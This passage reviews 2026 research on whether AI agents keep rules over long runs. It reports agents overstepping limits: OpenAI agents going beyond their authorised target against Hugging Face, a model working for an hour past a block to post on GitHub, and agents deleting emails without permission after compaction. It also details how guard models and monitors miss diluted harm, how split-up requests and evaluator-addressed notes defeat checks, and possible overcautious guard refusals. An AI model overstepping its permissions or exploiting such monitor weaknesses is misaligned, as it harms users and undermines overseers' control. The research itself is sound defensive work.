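OpenAI hasn't described its method, so these possibilities are inferred from common training techniques. The most direct would be reinforcement learning on long tasks that start with a rule. For example, a user tells a coding agent never to edit a certain folder, and 200 steps later the quickest way to fix a bug is to edit a file in that folder. The agent earns a reward only if it fixes the bug and leaves the folder unchanged. A script can check the folder by comparing its files before and after the task.

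A developer could vary the number of steps between the rule and the temptation to break it. In some runs, the user should later lift the rule, or the agent might learn to avoid the folder forever. This training would be expensive, because a run of several hours might show only once whether the agent kept the rule.

A method that needs fewer resources would start from recorded runs. The developer would cut a run just before an important decision and have the model continue it twice, once unchanged and once with the rule repeated at the end. If the model follows the rule only when reminded, the developer would train it to take the same action without the reminder. This would apply the idea behind LongPO and SoLoPO, which carry good behaviour from an easier input to a harder one.

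### Tests built from real incidents

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures of its long-running model. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model safer in production, but again gives no figures. It argues that an evaluation should match real use in the kind of task and the length of the run.

Chance alone is a good reason to make tests as long as the runs agents do in use. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking an unauthorised action at each step. About 5 per cent of 50-step tests would contain at least one such action, compared with 86 per cent of 2,000-step runs. Some failures also take time to develop. A test that ended after 20 minutes would have missed the GitHub post, because the model needed an hour to get past the block.

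However, a model can pass a test based on one incident and still fail in a slightly different situation. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test relates to the model's training and to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

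The card also reports a broader test that simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card's overview, OpenAI describes Astra as more resistant to jailbreaks "across longer trajectories", but doesn't say how long those trajectories were. Neither result shows how well Astra keeps to its instructions as a run gets longer.

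Astra is better at finding information in long inputs. OpenAI reports that it scored 96.3 per cent on a retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model is told what to look for in a retrieval test, so the score doesn't show whether an agent will remember a rule without being reminded. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a new user message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It says Astra handles this better but gives no score.

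### Training on unfinished runs

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, ReDiR, in much more detail. ReDiR deals with users who split a harmful task into requests that look ordinary on their own. For example, a user might ask an agent to list the folders in a system directory, and later ask it to delete each item on the list.

The researchers build training examples in four steps:

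1. They run the agent through the split-up requests and save the run up to the last request, before the agent acts on it. They discard runs in which the harm has already happened.
2. They state the whole task plainly in one place and have the same model respond to it eight times.
3. They keep responses that refuse the task and correctly issue the command to end the run. A program checks the format, and GPT-4.1-mini checks the reasoning.
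4. They pair a safe response with the saved run, as the action the agent should take at that point.

ReDiR uses much the same idea as LongPO, but LongPO's short input is only an excerpt, while ReDiR's plain statement includes the whole aim. Someone has to know that aim in advance, which is easy for a benchmark task and harder for a log from real use.

#### Gathering the evidence into a short view

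Dai and colleagues train a small addition to the agent's model and leave the model's own weights unchanged. Before every action, the addition reads the whole run and condenses it into eight vectors, which the agent then reads after the run itself. Signs of harm may be spread over many requests and tool results, and the vectors bring them together where the agent chooses its next action. In a test of 30 harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time with one or two vectors and never with eight.

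The final training set has just 36 harmful runs, from 21 tasks, and 20 harmless runs that help preserve the agent's ordinary behaviour. Training gives extra weight to the first 16 tokens of the safe response's reasoning and to the command that ends the run. Without the extra weight on the early tokens, attacks succeeded in a third of the 30 tasks. TRACE also depended heavily on weighting the start of a refusal.

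All the harmful training runs used file-handling tools. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tool or website. ToolShield gives the agent written lessons from earlier trials of its tools, and MAGE uses a second model to keep safety notes and check each action.

| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
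| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 49.2 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

With ReDiR, the agents deliberately ended 86 to 98 per cent of these runs before any harm occurred, so the low success rates don't just reflect agents that crashed or lost track of the task. ReDiR caused no refusals in 50 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

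The 295 tasks aren't a fully independent test of ReDiR, because Dai and colleagues chose some of its settings using two of the eight kinds of task, terminal and database. But on the other six kinds, attacks succeeded at most 13.3 per cent of the time.

ReDiR was much less effective against instructions hidden in tool results, which it was not trained to resist. On AgentDojo, a test of such attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate against Qwen from 20.7 to 13.1 per cent. MAGE cut it to 1.2 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

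#### Ten actions is a short run

The undefended agents took only about 7 to 11 actions per task, judging by their average time per task and per action. Dai and colleagues lengthened the histories by adding up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. Two or three of 30 attacks succeeded at every length, with no upward trend. On the ten file-handling tasks, though, successful attacks rose from none to two or three once the harmless requests were added. Ten tasks are too few to show whether the extra history weakened the defence, and a test with eight added requests is weak evidence about a run of several thousand actions.

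ReDiR also trains agents only to stop. But an agent told to leave a folder alone should keep working and avoid that folder. The procedure could probably produce examples of this by stating the rule next to the current step in the short view and using a permitted action as the target. Dai and colleagues didn't test this.

### When a summary drops the instruction

Agents that work for hours often fill their context windows. The software running the agent then has a model summarise the history, deletes the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and many systems do it when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full. If the summary leaves out an instruction, it is no longer in the input, so training the model to use distant text won't help.

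Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow a rule after their input is compacted. Seven models each received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in the input. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never been given the rule, they did what it forbids in 47 per cent of runs.

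These histories were short, about 5,900 tokens in one test, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries brief. The failures therefore came from what the summaries left out rather than from the length of the histories. Swapping summaries between models supports this. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's, so a model that follows rules reliably can still break them if another model writes its summaries.

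Compaction raised violations of a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models often follow those norms without being told. Safety training stores them in the model's weights, where a summary can't delete them. But a developer can't train a model in advance on every rule a customer might set.

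Whether a rule survives compaction also depends on where it appears. Rules in the system message survived because the software kept that message whole. After compaction, agents broke the same rules 50 points more often when the rules came from a user and 45 points more often when they came from the agent's stored memory.

#### Longer histories and stronger models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of histories of about 100,000 tokens kept, on average, only 17 per cent of the rules the researchers had inserted. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b was instructed to suggest emails to delete but take no action until told. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions.

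The summary omitted the rule in 75 of those 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent). Losing the rule therefore made a violation much more likely.

Summaries kept a smaller share of the rules as the histories grew longer. In one set of agent runs, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90 per cent of the rules. At 100,000 tokens, the best open model kept about 36 per cent in the standard test. The summaries stayed about the same length despite covering far more material, which left less room for the rules.

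The inserted rules had little to do with the surrounding text, and most of the summarising models were small, so the 17 per cent average is probably too pessimistic for leading models in real use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how those models perform. In that study, leading models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with up to six hours per task, under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access and no code derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9.

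Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. All three models had instructions to keep any constraints that should persist. Some of the increase over time may come from the mix of models. The two GPT models probably wrote most of the later summaries, since they compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, which usually doesn't include what the agent must not do.

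Developers could easily miss that rules are lost when the history is compacted, because changing how often this happened made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with million-token windows. The lost rules did not explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction. The long runs show that rules disappear, but the evidence that this leads to violations comes from the simpler tests by Chen and by Wang and colleagues.

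### Protecting rules from compaction

The simplest remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. Chen copied them into a protected block, which the software restored word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. The agents also completed 99 per cent of permitted tasks, versus 90 per cent when the rules were in the full history.

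Pinning, as Chen calls this, works only for rules that someone can write down as a quotable statement. It also depends on the agent knowing who has authority to change the rules. When a message falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn the pinned rule, agents broke it 17 per cent of the time. Labelling the rule as the operator's own reduced the rate only to 10 per cent.

Wang and colleagues used a small model to identify standing rules in each user message and copy them to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list included more than 90 per cent of the inserted rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the rule rose from about 54 per cent with ordinary compaction to between 93 and 96 per cent with the list. Prompting the summariser to look for such rules also helped, but it kept fewer than 40 per cent of them in long chats. A real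 product would also need a way to remove rules from the list when the user withdraws them.

Repeating a rule after compaction doesn't always make an agent follow it. When Wang and colleagues did this with an instruction not to delete emails, the agent still deleted some in 13 of 100 sessions. In one published example, the summary produced by compaction had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, an error that repeating the rule doesn't correct.

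Training might produce better summaries. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor already has its coding model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, this training does little to favour summaries that keep rules, but adding a penalty for breaking a rule after compaction would favour them. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a penalty. Salle and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 kept more rules because of its training or its general ability.

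OpenAI has introduced a different approach for Astra in its coding tool, Codex. Astra can keep notes when it moves to a new context window, and it can search earlier windows for requirements the notes left out. Nothing is permanently lost, but the agent has to decide to search. If its notes omit the instruction to leave a folder alone, it may have no reason to search before editing a file there. Pinning a rule avoids the need to search, because the rule stays in the input.

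Salle and colleagues tried something similar by saving the full history to a file before each compaction. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether the saved history helped agents follow their rules. A developer could test this by giving agents the same long tasks with ordinary summaries, a searchable history or pinned rules, then counting the rules they break under each.

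## Can the models that judge and filter read inputs this long?

Most guard models tested so far miss harmful text in long inputs. In the broadest test, they caught an average of 73 per cent of harmful samples in 256-word inputs but only 23 per cent in inputs of about 33,000 words. Stronger general-purpose models judge long inputs better, but there is little evidence about how well they judge safety at that length.

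How well these models read long inputs limits nearly every other method. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, training sets need labels, and many products rely on a guard model to block harmful content that the main model lets through. If a judge misses harm in a long input, the developer may reward a harmful response, label it safe or show it to a user. Research results also depend on judges. Llama Guard 3, the judge in the SafeEnd experiments, is one of the models that miss most of the harm in long inputs, though this matters less if it read only the final request and answer.

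In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge's trouble with long inputs can weaken training that relies on that judge. They took 4,000 prompts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, had a model answer each one twice, and used a reward model, which scores or ranks responses, to choose the answer to train on. Training improved the model's answers to questions about long texts when the reward model had been trained on long inputs, but an ordinary reward model gave no useful guidance. The experiment did not measure the safety of the answers.

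### Harmful samples hidden in Wikipedia text

*LongGuard* tests 13 open guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. It places harmful and harmless user requests and model responses at five positions in Wikipedia text. The inputs run from 256 to 32,768 words (about 44,000 tokens). The table shows the percentage of harmful samples that six of the guards caught, and the percentage of harmless ones they correctly passed at the longest length.

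| Guard model | Caught, 256 words | Caught, 4,096 | Caught, 32,768 | Harmless passed, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 98.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 56.9 |

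The average share of harmless samples that the guards passed hardly changed, at 87 per cent for the shortest inputs and 88 per cent for the longest. Most guards therefore became more permissive as inputs grew. WildGuard instead gave no readable verdict on 40 per cent of the longest inputs, and the researchers counted these as wrong answers. A product that blocked every input without a readable verdict would catch more harmful inputs than WildGuard's score suggests, but it would also block many harmless ones.

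A guard this permissive would be nearly useless for reinforcement learning, because it would reward harmful responses almost as much as safe ones. Suppose a response earns 1 point if the guard passes it and 0 if the guard flags it. At the average rates for 256 words, safe responses would earn 0.87 points and harmful ones 0.27. At 32,768 words, they would earn 0.88 and 0.77.

Guard models caught harmful requests more often at the start or end of the input than in the middle. The difference grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at about 16,000 words. At the longest length, detection of requests at the very end fell from 55 to 31 per cent. In model responses, the guards caught harmful content most often at the start, whatever the length.

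Wikipedia text on the same subject as the sample made detection slightly easier than random text did, by 2 to 4 points on average. Lu and colleagues found that a relevant document made the GPT-4o models they tested less safe, so the same document could make a harmful answer both more likely and slightly easier for a guard to detect.

### Why guards miss the harmful text

A guard might miss harmful text because the input is long or because the harmful part is a small share of it. *LongGuard* separates these causes by filling some inputs entirely with copies of one harmful sample. Detection fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest of these inputs, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text surrounded the sample. Most of the loss therefore comes from diluting the harmful text, though length alone also lowers detection.

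The researchers traced the effect of dilution inside six guards:

1. The guard reaches its verdict at the last token of its input, using attention to draw on the earlier text.
2. As the surrounding text grows, the harmful sample receives a smaller share of that attention. The share fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value while the input grew 128-fold.
3. The guard's score for "unsafe" falls relative to its score for "safe".
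4. When the "safe" score becomes the higher of the two, the guard passes the input.

These measures were also correlated after the researchers adjusted for length, but a correlation across six models doesn't prove that one step causes the next. Their interventions are better evidence. In inputs of roughly 8,000 to 33,000 words, hiding everything except the harmful sample raised detection from 48 to 70 per cent. Showing the guard an equal amount of random text instead lowered it to 24 per cent.

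That last figure also means the guards flagged nearly a quarter of inputs with no harmful sample in view. They may therefore have flagged some inputs in the main test without detecting the harmful sample.

A model computes attention in separate components called heads, and the 5 per cent of heads that attend most to harmful text provide between 28 and 52 per cent of the attention it receives. Multiplying selected heads' attention to the harmful text by eight raised detection by 6 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. Weak attention in the selected heads therefore explains part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

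### Two remedies without retraining

*LongGuard* describes two ways to counter dilution. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the guard judge each piece separately, and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. Attention-head sharpening makes the selected heads focus more on the text they already attend to most. Sharpening needs access to the guard's internals, while chunking works with any guard.

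The best chunk size or sharpening strength depends on length, so the researchers chose settings for each guard and length in advance. The system also keeps any "unsafe" verdict from the guard's first reading of the whole input. The table shows averages for six guards. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful.

| Measure (%) | Original | Sharpened | Chunked |
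|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Wikipedia test | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Many-shot attacks caught | 73.6 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| Harmful requests in generated text caught | 65.0 | 75.2 | 81.3 |
| Harmless items flagged, Wikipedia test | 16.9 | 21.9 | 29.4 |

Chunking helped most on long inputs. At 32,768 words, it raised the guards' average F1 from 40 to 79. The weakest guards gained most, while PolyGuard's average over five tests didn't improve. Both remedies also helped when chats, computer code or Chinese text replaced the English Wikipedia text.

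The score on many-shot attacks is perfect because almost every chunk of such a prompt contains a harmful example. But the test includes no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a content moderator's list of abusive messages would probably be flagged too. Many-shot attacks can also disrupt the guard itself. One guard, YuFeng-XGuard, originally caught only 11 per cent of them, because on 88 per cent the examples in the prompt stopped it from giving a valid verdict.

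False alarms accumulate because a single mistaken chunk condemns the whole input. If a guard wrongly flags each chunk with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, its false-alarm rate over *N* chunks is:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

With *f* at 1 per cent, the expected false-alarm rate is 47 per cent for 64 chunks and 99 per cent for 512. The measured rates at 32,768 words were lower, at 35 per cent for 64 large chunks and 75 per cent for 512 small ones. With the largest chunks, the last doubling of input length raised the rate by about 5 percentage points. If each further doubling did the same, the system would wrongly flag more than half of all harmless inputs that fill a million-token window. Real documents might cause more false alarms, because the researchers had already removed Wikipedia passages that guards flagged as suspicious.

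At the longest length, the system with chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. Sharpening also lowered the false-alarm rate on two tests of long model responses, so it may suit a product that must rarely interrupt legitimate users.

### A judge that reads a summary

Lu and colleagues avoided giving the final judge a long document. Their evaluator for the LongSafety benchmark uses GPT-4o mini in three roles:

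- **A risk analyser** reads only the user's instruction and describes what safe and unsafe responses might look like.
- **A summariser** reads the document and the instruction, then writes a short summary of the relevant points.
- **A safety judge** reads the instruction, the response, the risk analysis and the summary, and labels the response safe or unsafe.

The evaluator agreed with human labels on 92.0 per cent of 500 test cases, half of them safe and half unsafe. GPT-4o mini alone scored 86.0 per cent, and Llama Guard 3 scored 83.8 per cent. The three crowd workers who labelled the cases agreed only about 82 per cent of the time, and the researchers reviewed the disputed cases.

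The evaluator still scored 89.6 per cent without the summariser, so the summary changed the total by only 12 cases in 500. Most of the 500 cases can evidently be judged without knowing what the document says, perhaps because the instruction is harmful by itself. The 92 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the evaluator handles cases where the document determines whether a response is safe.

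The evaluator's errors also limit how high a safe model can score on the benchmark. The published scores imply that the evaluator correctly labelled about 222 of the 250 safe responses and 238 of the 250 unsafe ones. Because both of a model's answers must pass, a perfectly safe model would score about 79 per cent at the error rate for safe responses if the errors were independent, and at most 89 per cent if they always coincided. The two Claude 3.5 models scored 77 and 78 per cent, so they may be safer than their scores suggest. A perfectly safe model could score higher than these estimates, though, because a plain refusal is probably easier to label than other safe responses.

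A summary can also remove the detail that decides a case. Lu and colleagues consider it safe for a model to repeat examples of cyberattacks from an article that uses them to explain defences. If the summary describes the article only as covering computer security, the judge can't tell that the examples came from it, and may conclude that the model added them unprompted. The summary might also omit a warning that the response ignored. Even a more capable final judge can't recover details missing from the summary.

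### Reward models for long inputs

Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench to test reward models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The model reads a long text and a question, then chooses the better of two answers or ranks three or four. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between two answers, where guessing would score 50%. The last column covers safety comparisons only. "Trained" marks results after both stages of Tang and colleagues' training.

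| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 80.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3 | 55.5 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 | 48.6 | 49.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 62.7 | 54.8 | 80.9 | 61.4 |

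Some models became much worse as inputs got longer, but the pattern is less general than Tang and colleagues suggest. Scores far below 50 per cent often mean that a model didn't give its verdict in the required format. Gemini and Qwen2.5-72B had their best scores at the greatest length, so the comparisons there may be easier. The table is more useful for comparing models at one length than for measuring how much accuracy each loses as length increases.

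Tang and colleagues' training method starts with short extracts, much as LongPO does. A strong model judges two answers using only the relevant parts of a document. The researchers then restore the rest of the document around those parts. In a second stage, they train the reward model to give explanations that agree with its verdicts. Training took at most 36 hours on eight A100 processors.

The training data included safety judgements from a content-safety dataset called Aegis 2.0, but the four reward models that went through both stages averaged only 60 per cent on the long safety comparisons. They averaged 83 per cent on the safety questions in RewardBench, which uses short inputs. The questions differ, so length may not explain the whole gap, but a reward model that is wrong two times in five would be a poor basis for safety training.

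Newer judges do better on general tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81 per cent at every length, while a 4-billion-parameter judge fell from 78 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 44 per cent at 64,000, though only nine comparisons were that long. The study mainly covers decision models, which choose among fixed answers without generating text and are much cheaper to run. Even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs. Some decision models are also easy to manipulate. In a separate test on shorter inputs, a note addressed to the evaluator reversed from none to 49 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the model.

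*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such model, Jev, fell from 93.5 per cent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent at around 20,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. But longer texts aren't always harder to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect of response length varied across six datasets, and that some judges were more accurate on longer responses in one creative-writing set.

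### JANUS: predicting harm during an agent run

A guard for an agent has to act before harm occurs, when it has seen only part of the run. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called VANGUARD, which is trained to predict what the agent will do next and use that prediction to decide whether to stop it.

The guard was trained on agent runs that were generated with simulated tools and cut at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled each partial run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened afterwards. This gave 75,180 training examples. Any mistakes GPT-5.5 made in reading the runs went into the training data.

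VANGUARD learned by reinforcement learning to write a forecast and then give a verdict based on the partial run and the forecast. The reward for a forecast is:

forecast reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × average reward of the resulting verdicts

In the main experiments, λ is 0.5, so a forecast with a similarity of 0.6 that led to verdicts averaging 0.8 would earn 0.7. Rewarding only similarity or only useful verdicts made the guard worse at stopping attacks and more likely to interrupt harmless work.

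The table shows the percentage of attacks or unsafe runs that got past the guard. The third column gives the best result from six other defences.

| Benchmark | No guard | Best other defence | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| AgentLAB | 28.8 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2 | 32.3 | 7.5 |

On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, agents completed 68 per cent with or without VANGUARD. Xiong and colleagues didn't report harmless task completion for the other benchmarks. A guard that stopped every run would look perfect on those, so the large gain on LPS-Bench could partly come from excessive caution.

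The forecasts do seem to help. Training without them raised the average failure rate on three benchmarks from 7 to 15 per cent and cut AgentDojo task completion from 68 to 53 per cent. But forecasting can't fully replace later evidence. Given only the first quarter of each run, VANGUARD missed 28 per cent of attacks or unsafe runs, compared with 18 per cent when given half and 7 per cent when given everything up to the current step. These figures don't show whether accuracy holds when a run fills hundreds of thousands of tokens.

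### Whole, in chunks or as a summary?

Xiong and colleagues give an example of harm that a guard can detect only by connecting two distant steps. An agent sets up lighting software that depends on version R580 of a graphics driver. Later, for an unrelated machine-learning task, it plans to install version R590, which would break the lighting software.

| What the guard reads | What it could miss in this example |
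|---|---|
| The whole run | The link between the steps, even with both in view |
| Separate chunks | The conflict, if the steps are in different chunks |
| A summary | The conflict, if the summary omits the driver version |

Of these methods, only reading the whole run always keeps both facts available. But finding the facts may not be enough. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small open models often failed long versions of tasks they could solve when short, even when they could retrieve all the evidence. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents watches whole runs, but the company hasn't reported how the monitor's accuracy changes with run length.

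Chunking works well for a harmful passage that is recognisable by itself, but it can't detect the driver conflict unless both steps fall in the same chunk. A guard could instead read every pair of chunks. There would be 2,016 pairs for 64 chunks, and more than a million for an input that filled a million-token window. Each additional pair would also add a chance of a false alarm.

A summary takes much less compute to check, but one written before the agent plans the update might well omit the driver version, because nothing yet marks it as relevant. The summariser would be more likely to keep it if it were given the planned action and searched the earlier steps for anything that action might affect. Lu and colleagues' summariser is somewhat similar, since it reads the document alongside the user's instruction. An agent guard could extract possible conflicts from each chunk and pass them to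 a final judge. This would avoid checking every pair, but the guard would still have to detect, from the planned update and one old step, that the driver version matters.
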